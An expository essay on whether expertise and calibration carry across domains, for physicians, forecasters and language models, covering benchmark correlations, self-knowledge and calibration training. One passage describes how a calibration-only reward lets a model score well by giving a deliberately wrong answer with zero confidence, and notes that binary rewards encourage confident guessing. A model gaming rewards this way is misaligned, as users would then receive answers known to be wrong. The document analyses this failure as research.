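With r = 0.2 and n = 10, this gives 2 / 2.8 = 0.71. A physician's success on one case would then do little to predict success on the next, but a record over ten cases would predict the average over ten more fairly well. Mental tests already combine many answers, so comparing them with single medical cases exaggerates the conflict between Spearman and Elstein. Tetlock's forecasters were also scored on many questions combined, which may help explain why their skill seemed to carry across subjects.

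Real medical examinations are less consistent than this example. *How specific is case specificity?* estimates a reliability of 0.54 to 0.58, roughly the correlation expected between two equivalent versions of the examination. Comparisons between whole disciplines are more relevant to domain-bound expertise. In *Clinical competence*, Wimmers, Splinter and colleagues (2007) compared students' final scores in ten branches of medicine. The correlations were low to moderate, but the scores also reflected a general ability that didn't depend on the subject. Physicians' skill therefore seems to be partly general and partly specific to a discipline.

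People are inconsistent across situations outside medicine too. Eva (2003), in *On the generality of specificity*, notes that measures of personality in different situations usually correlate at less than 0.3. For example, a person who is shy at work may not be shy at home. Medical schools have responded to this inconsistency by observing students on many separate tasks before judging their competence.

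### Selection among experts

Selection also makes experts' scores in different domains look less correlated. Medical schools admit mostly people with good grades, and students who fail their exams don't become physicians. Physicians differ less in ability than the general public does, so luck and specific knowledge account for more of the differences in their scores.

Suppose that scores in domains A and B correlate at r among everyone, and that a school selects people by their score in A. If u is the spread of A scores among those selected, divided by the spread among everyone, the new correlation is

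ur / √(1 − r² + u²r²)

If selection halves the spread, a correlation of 0.5, typical of mental tests, falls to 0.28. That is within the range Norman gives for medical cases, even though selection hasn't changed how A and B are related in any individual.

We can't conclude that selection explains Elstein's result, because his participants included students as well as experienced physicians, and real schools don't select people by a single score. Still, a low correlation among experts is weak evidence that accuracy in the two domains is unrelated in general.

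Which correlation to use depends on the decision. A hospital choosing among qualified physicians needs the correlation among physicians, because all its candidates have already passed the selection process. A researcher studying whether people who are good at one subject tend to be good at another needs the correlation among a wider range of people.

### General capability in language models

Researchers now do the same kind of analysis on language models, using benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) collected scores on eight benchmarks in subjects such as general knowledge, mathematics and programming. The first component was close to an overall average. The next two gave extra weight to reasoning and programming, and the three together accounted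 for about 97% of the variation in scores. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models from a public website and had 591 left after removing near-copies.

More recent studies include newer models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026) both use results from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs the same tests on models from many developers. Zhu's data, from July 2026, include four benchmarks meant to resemble paid professional work or multi-step computer tasks. Krakauer collected published scores for 39 models, but only 19 had results on all five benchmarks in his main analysis.

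| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Share of variation explained by one dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | nearly 80% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |

Some of these shares come from principal components and others from factor analysis, so small differences between them mean little. Zhu's 96 also include some models more than once, set to do different amounts of reasoning. But all five shares are higher than the 40–50% usual for people. In Zhu's data, every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.79. The work-related benchmarks correlated with the academic ones almost as strongly as with one another.

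Ilić and Gignac give several reasons why the general factor might be stronger in models than in people. Half of their tests had 300 or more questions, and a model doesn't get tired, so the scores contain little random error. Among the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63 instead of 0.73. Their tests were also more alike than the tests psychologists give people, since none required spatial ability. But similarity doesn't fully explain the difference, because even the verbal parts of a standard human intelligence test correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60.

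Subject names are a poor guide to which test scores correlate. In Ilić and Gignac's data, a test of law, ethics and philosophy correlated with a test of health knowledge at 0.98. Two short tests of elementary mathematics correlated with each other at only 0.35, the lowest figure in the study. The average model got about a third of these mathematics questions right, little better than the quarter expected from guessing among four answers, so many of the scores may have been largely luck.

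Studies also differ in how many abilities they find beyond the general one. Ryan Burnell and colleagues found three factors in 29 models, and a later study found eight in 60 models. Zhu attributes such differences partly to researchers' rules for deciding when a factor is large enough to count. The *ADELE technical blog* adds that the tests may not cover all relevant abilities. A strong general factor therefore describes a particular collection of models and benchmarks, and doesn't show that performance on every possible task is related to it.

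### One ability or many investments

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, found a weaker general dimension in a broader collection of 39 benchmarks, which its Epoch Capabilities Index combines into one score. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that the first component of the benchmark scores accounts for about half the variation. Many models had no score on some benchmarks, so Epoch AI filled the gaps with estimates based on similar cases.

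The second component separates models that are good at doing tasks on a computer from models that are good at vision and the hardest mathematics. The five models at the computer-task end were all Anthropic's Claude models, and the five at the other end were all from OpenAI. This component was only borderline significant, but it fits Anthropic's emphasis on coding agents.

Epoch AI describes two possible reasons for the general dimension. In a "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and improving it makes them better at everything. In a "contingent" world, abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers invest in each. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. But on a task that no developer has worked on, a better model should do better in the deep world and might not in the contingent one.

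Epoch AI takes the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world. The training experiments, in which mathematics practice did little to improve performance on logic puzzles, also support it. A more direct test would check whether scores on an unusual task follow the general dimension. But few people outside the companies know what is in a model's training data, so it's hard to know which tasks are unusual for it.

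### Better models and later models

Models also differ in age far more than the people in a typical study differ in schooling. A model from 2019 is much worse than one from 2025 at nearly everything, and this gap alone makes scores on different benchmarks correlate.

Suppose that older models average 40% in two domains and newer ones average 80% in both. Within each generation, scores have a standard deviation of 10 points in each domain, and being better in one domain has nothing to do with being better in the other. With equal numbers of old and new models, the correlation across all of them is

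20² / (20² + 10²) = 0.8

The 20 is the difference, in percentage points, between each generation's average and the overall average of 60%. This correlation could help someone choose between an old and a new model, but not between two new ones.

In Epoch AI's figures, the median rank correlation between benchmarks was 0.73. It was 0.68 between benchmarks of different kinds, such as mathematics and coding, and 0.79 between benchmarks of the same kind. Another passage reverses these last two figures, but the gap is modest either way. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks that include models from many years tend to correlate more strongly than those limited to recent models, which is the same effect as selection among physicians.

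Zhu tried to remove the effect of age by subtracting the part of each score that a model's release date predicts. The general factor's share of the variation common to the benchmarks fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. With only 96 cases, the true change could be anything from a small rise to a fall of about 33 percentage points. Zhu also describes an earlier analysis in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026), where adjusting for model size lowered the average correlation from 0.64 to 0.48, about the same as for human mental tests.

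These adjustments can remove too much, because later and larger models are often better, possibly because a general ability improved. Still, the results show that a correlation across all models can overstate how much a buyer learns by comparing current models.

Krakauer suggests that the general factor is weakening as developers specialize. On four benchmarks, its share fell from 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% among those released from September 2024 onward. But the later group contained only four models, so one unusual model could change the result greatly. Zhu's much larger 2026 collection still has a strong general factor, although it covers a wider range of models.

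### What a score in one domain implies for another

Suppose that models average 70% in domain A and 70% in domain B, with a standard deviation of 10 points in each. One model scores 90% in A. Its expected score in B is

mean of B + r × (SD of B / SD of A) × (score in A − mean of A)

where SD is the standard deviation and r is the correlation between the domains. With a correlation of 0.2, the expected score is 70 + 0.2 × 20 = 74%. With 0.8, it is 70 + 0.8 × 20 = 86%. The typical error of the prediction is

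SD of B × √(1 − r²)

or 9.8 points with a correlation of 0.2 and 6 points with 0.8. If the errors follow a bell curve, about two thirds of such models will score within that distance of the prediction. The table also gives the chance that the model beats one that scored an average 70% in A.

| | Correlation of 0.2 | Correlation of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score in B | 74% | 86% |
| Typical error | 9.8 points | 6 points |
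| Chance of beating the model that was average in A | 61% | 97% |
| Chance of scoring at least 90% in B | 5% | 25% |

With the higher correlation, the model that did better in A will almost certainly do better in B, but it has only a one in four chance of scoring 90% again. A correlation helps people choose between two models, but not decide whether either is good enough to use.

The model's expected score in B depends on how hard B is, which the correlation doesn't measure. If models averaged 40% in B instead of 70%, with the same standard deviation and a correlation of 0.8, the expected score would be 56%. The model would probably still be one of the best available, but it would get nearly half the answers wrong. Epoch AI therefore publishes a separate curve for each benchmark to convert a model's general capability into an expected score.

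In Zhu's data, models' average scores on eleven benchmarks accounted for about 77% of the variation in their scores on a twelfth when the twelfth was work-related, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.88. The typical prediction error was 0.47 standard deviations, or 4.7 points on the scale of the example. Using three factors instead of a plain average raised the 77% to 81%, so knowing a model's particular strengths improved the predictions slightly over knowing only its overall level.

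The test was easier than predicting performance in a new field, because Zhu withheld only one benchmark at a time and the other three work-related benchmarks remained among the eleven used to make the prediction. The models also ranged from weak to strong, which raises the correlation. All twelve scores came from benchmarks, so Zhu does not establish whether benchmark scores predict performance in real professional work.

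Ruan and colleagues made a harder prediction. They used GPT-4's scores on simpler benchmarks to predict how well it would do at tasks such as operating software. Their formula was based only on weaker models, and the prediction was accurate. But they already had the weaker models' scores on those tasks. Without those scores, they couldn't have known how hard the tasks were or which benchmark scores were relevant.

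The formula needs the same information. It assumes that the relation between A and B is a straight line, and that predictions are equally uncertain for strong and weak models. Both assumptions can fail near the top of a benchmark, where scores can't rise much further. The formula also assumes that the model being judged resembles those used to calculate the correlation. A model trained specifically to do well in A may score 90% there but lack the general ability of other models with that score.

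Above all, B has to resemble the domains researchers used to estimate the correlation. A correlation of 0.8 between mathematics and coding is little evidence of how either relates to reading children's X-rays. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* interprets its strong general factor partly as a weakness of current benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing. If so, the high correlations come from a narrow group of tasks, and the true correlation with an unfamiliar task could be much closer to 0.2. Scoring even a few dozen models on a sample of the new task would give a rough estimate of its difficulty and its correlation with the old ones.

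## Whether experts and AI systems know where their competence ends

Someone with no accuracy scores from a new field may still know how confident an expert or AI system claims to be. If confidence fell whenever accuracy fell, consulting experts outside their field would be much less dangerous. When a physician is right about half of all unfamiliar cases, saying so gives the patient a reason to get a second opinion, whereas sounding 90% sure does not. Calibration could therefore be useful in a new field even where accuracy is poor, if the calibration itself carries over.

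### Rain and pneumonia

The US National Weather Service has given the public a probability of rain since 1965, according to *The Use of Credible Intervals in Temperature Forecasting*. For years afterwards, its temperature forecasts gave only a single figure or a range. In *Credible Interval Temperature Forecasting*, Murphy and Winkler (1974) asked forecasters to attach a probability to a range, such as a 75% chance of a maximum between 64 and 70 degrees. In *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, Murphy and Winkler (1977) drew on both routine forecasts and experiments and concluded that forecasters can state reliable probabilities, which in meteorology means well-calibrated ones, for rain and for temperature.

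The forecasters' calibration seems to have carried over from rain to temperature, although they had years of daily practice with rain probabilities and little with temperature probabilities. But the new task was only slightly different from their usual work. They had been predicting temperatures for years and learning the next day how far off they were, so they already had a good idea of the size of their errors.

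Physicians did less well in Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead's *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting* (1981). At an outpatient clinic, they overestimated the probability that their patients had pneumonia. Much of their medical knowledge was still sound. They recognized which symptoms were better evidence than others, both when a symptom was present and when it was absent, and they seemed to use base rates correctly.

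The two groups received very different feedback. Forecasters soon learn whether it rained. Larrick and Feiler point out that emergency physicians see the immediate result of a decision but often not the later results, which also depend on other treatment and on what the patient does. Doctors also see a biased sample of outcomes because only some patients come back. A clinic physician may never learn that a suspected pneumonia was only a bad cold.

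But feedback may not be the whole explanation. Missing a case of pneumonia can be fatal, while an unnecessary X-ray does little harm, so physicians may prefer to overestimate the risk of pneumonia. Forecasters also state probabilities every day as part of their job, which most physicians don't.

### Expected calibration error

Researchers often summarize calibration with a single number, the expected calibration error. They sort judgments into groups, usually ten, by stated confidence and find the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group. The error is the average of these gaps, weighted by group size, and zero means perfect calibration.

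Suppose that a physician sees 100 patients with coughs. The physician gives 40 of them an 80% chance of pneumonia and the other 60 a 20% chance. In fact, 12 patients in the first group (30%) and three in the second (5%) have it. The expected calibration error is

0.4 × |0.80 − 0.30| + 0.6 × |0.20 − 0.05| = 0.20 + 0.09 = 0.29

This physician is poorly calibrated, but their discrimination is fair, with an AUC of 0.74. A clinic with good records could correct the estimates by reading "80%" as 30% and "20%" as 5%. That would reduce the calibration error to zero without the physician learning anything. At a new clinic, nobody could work out the right correction without knowing the outcomes of some patients there.

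A physician who gave every patient a 15% chance, the overall rate in this group, would have a calibration error of zero even if they couldn't tell which patients were more likely to have the outcome. Calibration error is therefore most informative alongside accuracy and AUC.

### Claims of impossible knowledge

Researchers can test whether people know the limits of their knowledge by asking them about things that don't exist. In *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds*, Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2015) asked people how much they knew about personal finance, then how well they knew various financial terms, some of them invented. People who rated their financial knowledge more highly claimed to know more of the invented terms, regardless of how much they actually knew. The Association for Psychological Science's *Self-Proclaimed Experts More Vulnerable to the Illusion of Knowledge* quotes Atir as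 saying that people who think they know a lot may find it especially hard to judge their own knowledge.

People who thought they knew biology well tended to claim knowledge of invented biological terms in particular. Self-rated knowledge still predicted such claims when people were warned that some terms were made up. In a final experiment, the researchers led some people to feel more expert in geography, and those people were more likely to say they had heard of places that don't exist. This suggests that feeling like an expert is at least partly the cause of these false claims.

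The Psychologist concludes from this research that experts can find it difficult to recognize when they are out of their depth. That conclusion goes beyond the experiments, which tested people who considered themselves knowledgeable, rather than proven experts, on subjects they felt they knew. An economist who falsely claims to recognize a financial term might readily admit to knowing nothing about geology. If overclaiming stays within the subject, as the biology result suggests, it may be less of a problem far from a person's field than close to it.

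Matthew Fisher and Frank Keil also tested people on their own subject in a 2016 study. Participants rated how well they could explain various topics, tried to explain them, and then rated themselves again. A large drop in the second rating meant that they had overestimated themselves at first. People with more education judged their understanding of ordinary topics fairly accurately, but overestimated it on topics related to their college major. Fisher and Keil attribute this to people remembering that they once understood the subject without realizing how much detail they have since forgotten. Something similar may happen to a specialist who moves into management and returns years later to give technical advice. However, a college major is a modest form of expertise, and the study measured people's opinions of their own explanations, so it is only indirect evidence about accuracy.

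### Estimates inside and outside a field

Craig McKenzie, Michael Liersch and Ilan Yaniv (2008) compared estimates made with and without expertise, which the other two studies didn't do. They asked students at the University of California, San Diego, and information technology professionals for estimates about both the university and the technology industry, so each group was expert on one subject and not the other. For each quantity, participants gave a range that they were 90% sure contained the true value.

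Such ranges usually contain the truth only about half the time, and the experts in this study did no better than the novices. The experts' ranges were centred closer to the truth, but they were also narrower, which roughly cancelled out the advantage.

Suppose, for example, that an expert's best guess is usually off by about 15 units and the expert gives a range of 10 units on either side. A novice is usually off by about 45 and gives a range of 30 on either side. Their ranges miss the true value about equally often, but the expert's estimate is three times as precise. The novice seems to know that the guess is poor and has widened the range, though not by enough.

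Outside their own field, people's confidence seems to have fallen about as much as their accuracy. They were overconfident everywhere, but no more so outside their field than inside it. This is more encouraging than the shared overconfidence suggests, because someone who knew how overconfident a person was on familiar questions could have used the same correction on unfamiliar ones.

This may not hold in every case. As questions become harder, confidence usually falls more slowly than accuracy, even among people trained in probability. The boundary was also obvious in McKenzie and colleagues' study, since technology professionals know without any special insight that student life in San Diego is outside their field. It is much less obvious to an emergency physician looking at a small child's X-ray.

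### What Kahneman and Klein disagree about

Kahneman and Klein agree in *Conditions for intuitive expertise* that people can't judge an intuition by how certain it feels. An answer comes to mind with no sign of whether experience or a misleading shortcut produced it. For example, in one puzzle a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people immediately think the ball costs ten cents. The right answer is five cents. About half the students at top American universities get it wrong, as do up to 90% of students elsewhere.

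According to the same article, people often feel confident because the pieces of information they have fit together, even if the information is poor. Two reports from the same unreliable source agree, so they make a conclusion feel more certain without making it more likely to be true. This can easily happen to people outside their field, where they may not know that the reports share a source.

Kahneman's own experience made him sceptical. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, he interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell how they would perform. Results from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless as predictions. Yet he still felt that he understood each new candidate, an experience he called the illusion of validity.

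He thinks overconfidence is a particular danger for professionals who apply knowledge gained for one purpose to another. A financial analyst who is rightly confident about a company's business may feel equally sure about whether its shares are underpriced. In Tetlock's study, too, experts who knew their subject well were right less often than they expected.

Klein mostly studied people such as firefighters and nurses, who seemed to him less prone to this mistake. He thinks weather forecasters, engineers and logistics specialists typically resist requests for judgments outside their competence. A forecaster knows that someone in another region understands the weather there better, and a structural engineer knows when a problem calls for a chemical engineer. Klein suggests that these experts are careful because being wrong puts them at direct personal risk. Standard methods and clear feedback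 may also help them see the limits of their competence.

The article cites no study for this claim about declining questions, so it remains an experienced observer's impression. A proper test would give professionals questions from inside and outside their field, let them decline any, and then check whether they would have got the declined ones wrong. The questions would also need to be free of obvious clues, such as the name of another profession.

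Klein also argues that recognizing an unusual case is part of expertise. Some physicians notice that a patient's symptoms fit no familiar disease, so they stop and search more carefully. Kahneman accepts this because these physicians are detecting something odd about the patient, not examining their own feeling of certainty. He and Klein therefore disagree less than they first seem to. A person may be good at noticing unusual cases but bad at telling which of their own confident answers are wrong.

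Relying on strangeness can fail because some unfamiliar cases look familiar. The article describes research on nurses who could detect dangerous infections in newborn babies before blood tests did. A few of the signs they used were the opposite of the signs in adults, so a nurse who had worked only with adults might see nothing unusual in a sick baby. The chest X-ray program made the reverse mistake when it took a baby's healthy thymus for disease.

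### Language models estimating their own success

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested Anthropic's models, the largest of which had 52 billion parameters, on two kinds of self-assessment: how likely a given answer was to be correct, and whether the model could answer a question at all. The models are now very old by the field's standards, but the study is still useful because it shows in detail how self-assessment can fail on a new task.

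The simplest test used multiple-choice questions with lettered options, where researchers can read off the probability a model assigns to each letter. The larger models were well calibrated on a wide range of subjects, and a model's calibration on a task had no noticeable relation to its accuracy. On hard tasks, models gave their answers suitably low probabilities, which is good evidence that confidence can fall along with accuracy, at least in this format.

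But when Kadavath and colleagues replaced one answer option with "none of the above", both accuracy and calibration became significantly worse. The same problem arises on a larger scale at the edge of a domain, where the right response may be to reject all the familiar answers.

The researchers also had a model write its own answer and then estimate the probability that it was true. Without examples, its estimates were badly calibrated and tended to stay near 50%. After the model saw 20 examples of such assessments on the same task, its estimates were reasonably calibrated. To get this improvement on a new task, a user would have to collect examples from that task and find out which answers were right.

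The researchers tested whether a model could recognize questions it would be able to answer. They gave it each trivia question 30 times and took the share of right answers as the correct estimate, so 20 right answers meant an estimate of two thirds. They trained the model to give this estimate before answering, then tried it on other kinds of task. They also trained a version on trivia, arithmetic, story completion and short Python programs. They trained neither version on the mathematics word problems in the last row.

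| Task | AUC after trivia only | AUC after four tasks | Brier score after trivia only | Brier score after four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| Story completion | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.11 |
| Python programs | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Mathematics word problems | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.12 |

The arithmetic scores show that a model's ability to rank problems by its chance of solving them can carry over to a new field without its calibration. After training on trivia alone, the model already usually gave higher probabilities to the arithmetic problems it would solve than to those it would not, with an AUC of 0.93. But the probabilities were at the wrong level, so its Brier score was more than four times as high as after training on arithmetic. The second Epic sepsis model similarly ranked patients well but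 needed a different alert threshold in each health system.

The model's estimates were less accurate for story completion. Their Brier score was 0.43, where lower is better, and always saying 50% would have scored 0.25. The model gave low estimates for nearly every story, including the ones it could complete.

On new tasks, most of the model's errors came from doubting answers it would have got right. Kahneman fears the opposite in human experts. Underconfidence is generally the safer mistake, since it leads to unnecessary caution instead of false assurance, but users couldn't count on the model to err in that direction. On the mathematics word problems, the model trained on trivia was mostly underconfident, while the one trained on four tasks was overconfident, even though the broader training improved the estimates overall.

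The estimates also changed sensibly with new information. The model gave itself an 18% chance of knowing which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013. When the researchers added a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, the estimate rose to 78%. Hints also raised the estimates for the mathematics problems. Good hints raised them more than bad ones, although the bad ones still partly misled the model.

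It is less clear whether a model was assessing its own knowledge or had learned which questions are hard for any model. To separate these explanations, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of equal size that had learned from different text. The first model gave itself an average chance of 46% on questions that only it got right, and 41% on questions that only the second got right. The second model gave itself 48% on questions that only it got right, and 41% on those that only the first got right. Each model's estimates therefore partly reflected its own strengths, but a gap of about six points is small. Much of the estimate seems to reflect general difficulty, which is useful to know but may not reveal a weakness specific to one system.

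### Training that encourages guessing

Training with verifiable rewards can encourage models to guess. Usually, a correct answer earns 1, while a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns 0, and there is no extra penalty for being confidently wrong. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) made the reward also depend on the model's stated confidence. The model gives an answer and a probability that it is right, then receives the usual 1 or 0 minus the squared difference between that probability and the result. This squared difference is the Brier score for a single answer.

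If an answer has a probability p of being right and the model says q, the expected reward is

p − [p(1 − p) + (q − p)²] = p² − (q − p)²

The model therefore does best by reporting exactly p. Because p² is larger for answers that are more likely to be right, the model still gains by choosing the best answer it can find.

This second property is easy to lose. Some earlier methods rewarded only calibration, so a model could do perfectly by giving an answer it knew was wrong and adding that it had no confidence in it. Combining the usual reward with a logarithmic score, another common way to judge probabilities, has the same flaw. A model with a 30% chance of being right, and honest about it, would expect a reward of

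0.3 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.7 ln 0.7 = −0.31

A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero would earn 0, which is better than the honest answer would earn. With the Brier score, the honest answer earns 0.09 and the deliberately wrong one still earns 0.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require facts from more than one paragraph. For two thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer. In a separate experiment, they trained the model on 15,000 mathematics problems. They tested each version on its own kind of problem and on several other kinds, including trivia, common sense and advanced science.

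| Training | Accuracy in the training domain | Calibration error in the training domain | Accuracy elsewhere | Calibration error elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (compared on HotpotQA) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA, usual reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA, calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| None (compared on mathematics) | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
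| Mathematics, usual reward | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Mathematics, calibration reward | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

The usual reward produced a model whose stated confidence was almost meaningless. Its accuracy was 63% on HotpotQA and 53.9% on the other tests, with calibration errors of 0.37 and 0.46. In both cases, accuracy and calibration error add up to about 100%. Since the calibration errors came from overconfidence, the model must have claimed to be nearly certain on average. Its Brier scores, also 0.37 and 0.46, are what a model would get by always saying 100%. Its AUC was 0.50, no better than chance. Accuracy was lower outside the training domain, but confidence didn't fall.

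By the same calculation, the original model's average confidence was about 93%, both on HotpotQA and elsewhere. The model was therefore already overconfident before the usual training, which removed the little uncertainty that remained while accuracy outside the training domain stayed about the same.

The calibration reward made a large difference and barely reduced accuracy. Calibration carried over to other tasks only partly. The error there was 0.21, less than half the error with the usual reward but seven times the error on HotpotQA. As with Kadavath and colleagues' arithmetic problems, discrimination held up better than the level of confidence did. The AUC was 0.69 on HotpotQA and 0.68 on other tasks, though after the training on mathematics it fell from 0.67 to 0.60.

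An error of 0.03 also makes the model sound better at judging its answers than it was. Its Brier score on HotpotQA was 0.21 (lower is better), but it could have scored 0.235 by giving 62%, its accuracy, as its confidence in every answer. Most of the improvement came from learning the right general level of confidence, and only a little from telling correct answers from incorrect ones. That general level is the part most likely to be wrong in a new field.

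Asking a model to analyse its uncertainty helped less than changing the reward used to train it. When the researchers told the model trained with the usual reward to do this analysis before stating a probability, its error fell from 0.37 to 0.34 on HotpotQA and from 0.46 to 0.39 elsewhere. A model trained with the calibration reward had lower errors, 0.09 on HotpotQA and 0.26 elsewhere, even when they told it to skip the analysis.

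Outside mathematics, choosing a model by calibration alone would have meant choosing the least accurate one. The best-calibrated version, which was first trained on examples of uncertainty analysis by a stronger model, had a calibration error of only 0.18 but answered just 43.8% of the questions correctly. The original model was more accurate, possibly because the additional training caused the new version to lose some of its earlier knowledge.

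Some of the remaining mistakes resemble those of Tetlock's foxes in the Quebec exercise. Damani and colleagues asked a model the same question several times and added up its confidence in each different answer. After calibration training, the total was close to 1 on HotpotQA but often higher on other tasks, so the model gave too much credence to answers that couldn't all be right. Training with the usual reward produced even higher totals.

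People's calibration also improves with training, and the improvement carries over only partly to other tasks. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Training for Calibration*, gave people repeated practice at stating probabilities, with detailed feedback. Their calibration improved, and they did somewhat better on several related tasks but no better on two others. A shorter course of three sessions had much the same effect. About a third of the participants used probabilities well on some tasks before any training, and the researchers couldn't say why.

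The AI results come from one fairly small model, tested on questions with short answers that a program could check. They don't show how well today's much larger commercial systems are calibrated. The figures for other tasks are also averages over very different subjects, so a model may be much more overconfident in one subject than it is on average.

### Declining to answer

Stated confidence is most useful if it helps a system decide when not to answer. Suppose that a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one costs c and declining is worth 0. Answering is worthwhile if

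p > c / (1 + c)

where p is the chance of being right. If a mistake does three times as much harm as a right answer does good, the system should decline whenever p is below 75%. If a mistake costs nothing, as with the usual training reward, it should always answer. This fits Klein's suggestion that forecasters and engineers decline questions because they pay for their mistakes.

The rule works only if the stated probability is informative. A model that gives every answer a probability near 100% would never decline a question, however harmful a mistake would be. A model with good discrimination but poor calibration would do better, because a user could find a suitable threshold by trial, though that threshold might be wrong in the next domain. Under the 75% rule, a model that assigns 80% to answers that are right 60% of the time would answer questions it should decline, and an underconfident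 model would decline many it could answer.

Zhiting Mei and colleagues found in 2025 that models trained to reason at length are often overconfident, and that reasoning for longer can make them more so. But they also found that models could sometimes improve their calibration by examining their own reasoning. Longer reasoning may therefore help if the model looks for mistakes, and do harm if it only adds arguments for its first answer.

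The other study, by Polina Kirichenko and colleagues, introduced AbstentionBench, a set of questions that a model should decline to answer, for example because they omit necessary information or rest on a false assumption. Language models often answered them anyway. Additional training in reasoning tended to make this worse, even in mathematics and science, where developers concentrate such training. Training that improves a model's ability to solve mathematics problems can therefore make it less likely to notice when a problem has no solution.

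## The feedback conditions under which reliable intuition forms

How a judge learned may be a better sign of accuracy than the judge's confidence, which is unreliable. In *Conditions for intuitive expertise*, Kahneman and Klein recommend two checks before trusting an intuition. The task must offer cues that predict the outcome, and the judge must have had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those cues. These checks might help even where there is no track record, as is often the case when someone puts an AI system to a new use.

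### Recognition in fires, hospitals and stock markets

Kahneman and Klein adopt Herbert Simon's definition of intuition as nothing more than recognition. A cue in the situation brings back a memory, which provides the answer. A nurse who senses that a baby is ill is doing much the same as a child who sees a dog and knows it isn't a cat. The child can recognize the dog without being able to say which features distinguish it, but those features must be present.

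Klein came to this view by studying commanders of firefighting companies in the 1980s. He and his colleagues expected the commanders to save time by comparing only two options, but found that they usually considered just one. A commander recognized the kind of fire, thought of an action that suited it and imagined carrying it out. If the action seemed likely to work, the commander ordered it, and if not, changed it or went on to the next idea. This method works well only when the first idea is usually sound, and these commanders had more than a decade of real and imagined fires to draw on.

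Some nurses detected infections in newborn babies before blood tests did, but at first they could not explain how. Researchers asked them about particular incidents and compiled a list of signs, some of which had never appeared in the nursing or medical literature. Nurses at a second hospital confirmed the list, and new nurses now learn the signs in a training programme. The nurses' intuition therefore seems to have been based on real features of the babies. But Kahneman and Klein don't report how often the nurses raised false alarms, so we can't tell how accurate they were.

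Stock pickers have no such features to recognize. If public information showed that a share would rise, investors would already have bought it and pushed up the price. Kahneman and Klein therefore trust a fire commander's feeling that a building will collapse more than a trader's about a stock. For the same reason, financial analysts' skill at judging a company doesn't extend to judging whether its shares are underpriced.

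People can use valid cues only if they have had a chance to learn them. A child can learn to tell dogs from cats after a few examples, while becoming a chess master takes about 10,000 hours of practice by one estimate. Firefighters with decades of experience may still be unprepared for a skyscraper fire in which the steel's fireproofing is unexpectedly damaged. There are probably warning signs before such a building collapses, but hardly anyone has seen enough of these fires to learn the signs.

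Cues can be valid without making the outcome certain. Poker players can learn to recognize a good bet even though many good bets lose. Kahneman and Klein count poker as a high-validity task because the better choice reliably improves a player's chances.

### Shanteau's two lists

The psychologist James Shanteau had earlier compared professions in which experience brings skill with those in which it doesn't. In *Competence in experts* (1992), he argues that researchers disagreed about how skilled experts are because they had studied experts in different fields. Researchers who studied decisions mostly looked at fields that deal with human behaviour, such as clinical psychology, and found little skill, while those who studied thinking mostly looked at fields such as physics, where the objects of study don't change, and found a great deal.

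| Evidence on experienced professionals | Occupations |
|---|---|
| Real expertise | Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters, insurance analysts |
| Poor performance | Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts |
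| Both, depending on the task | Nurses, physicians, auditors |

Kahneman and Klein use the term fractionated expertise for the mixed results of nurses, physicians and auditors, and suspect that most professions are like this. An auditor may be good at checking what customers owe a company and much worse at spotting fraud. Weather forecasters are better at predicting rain and temperature than hail. Often the same person gets good feedback on short-term judgments and very little on long-term ones. An intelligence analyst may learn within days whether they read a foreign minister's speech correctly, but wait years to learn whether their forecast of the regime's future was right.

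The lists warrant some caution because studies judge experts by different standards. *Conditions for intuitive expertise* explains that researchers who admire experts usually compare them with the best people in the profession, while sceptics compare them with the best available formula. Experienced clinicians who do better than beginners but worse than the formula could therefore count as skilled in one study but not in another.

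### Feedback that confirms a mistake

Hogarth illustrates a wicked environment with the case of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to tell which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He examined their tongues by touch, and many of those he suspected soon fell ill. He was infecting them because he didn't wash his hands between patients.

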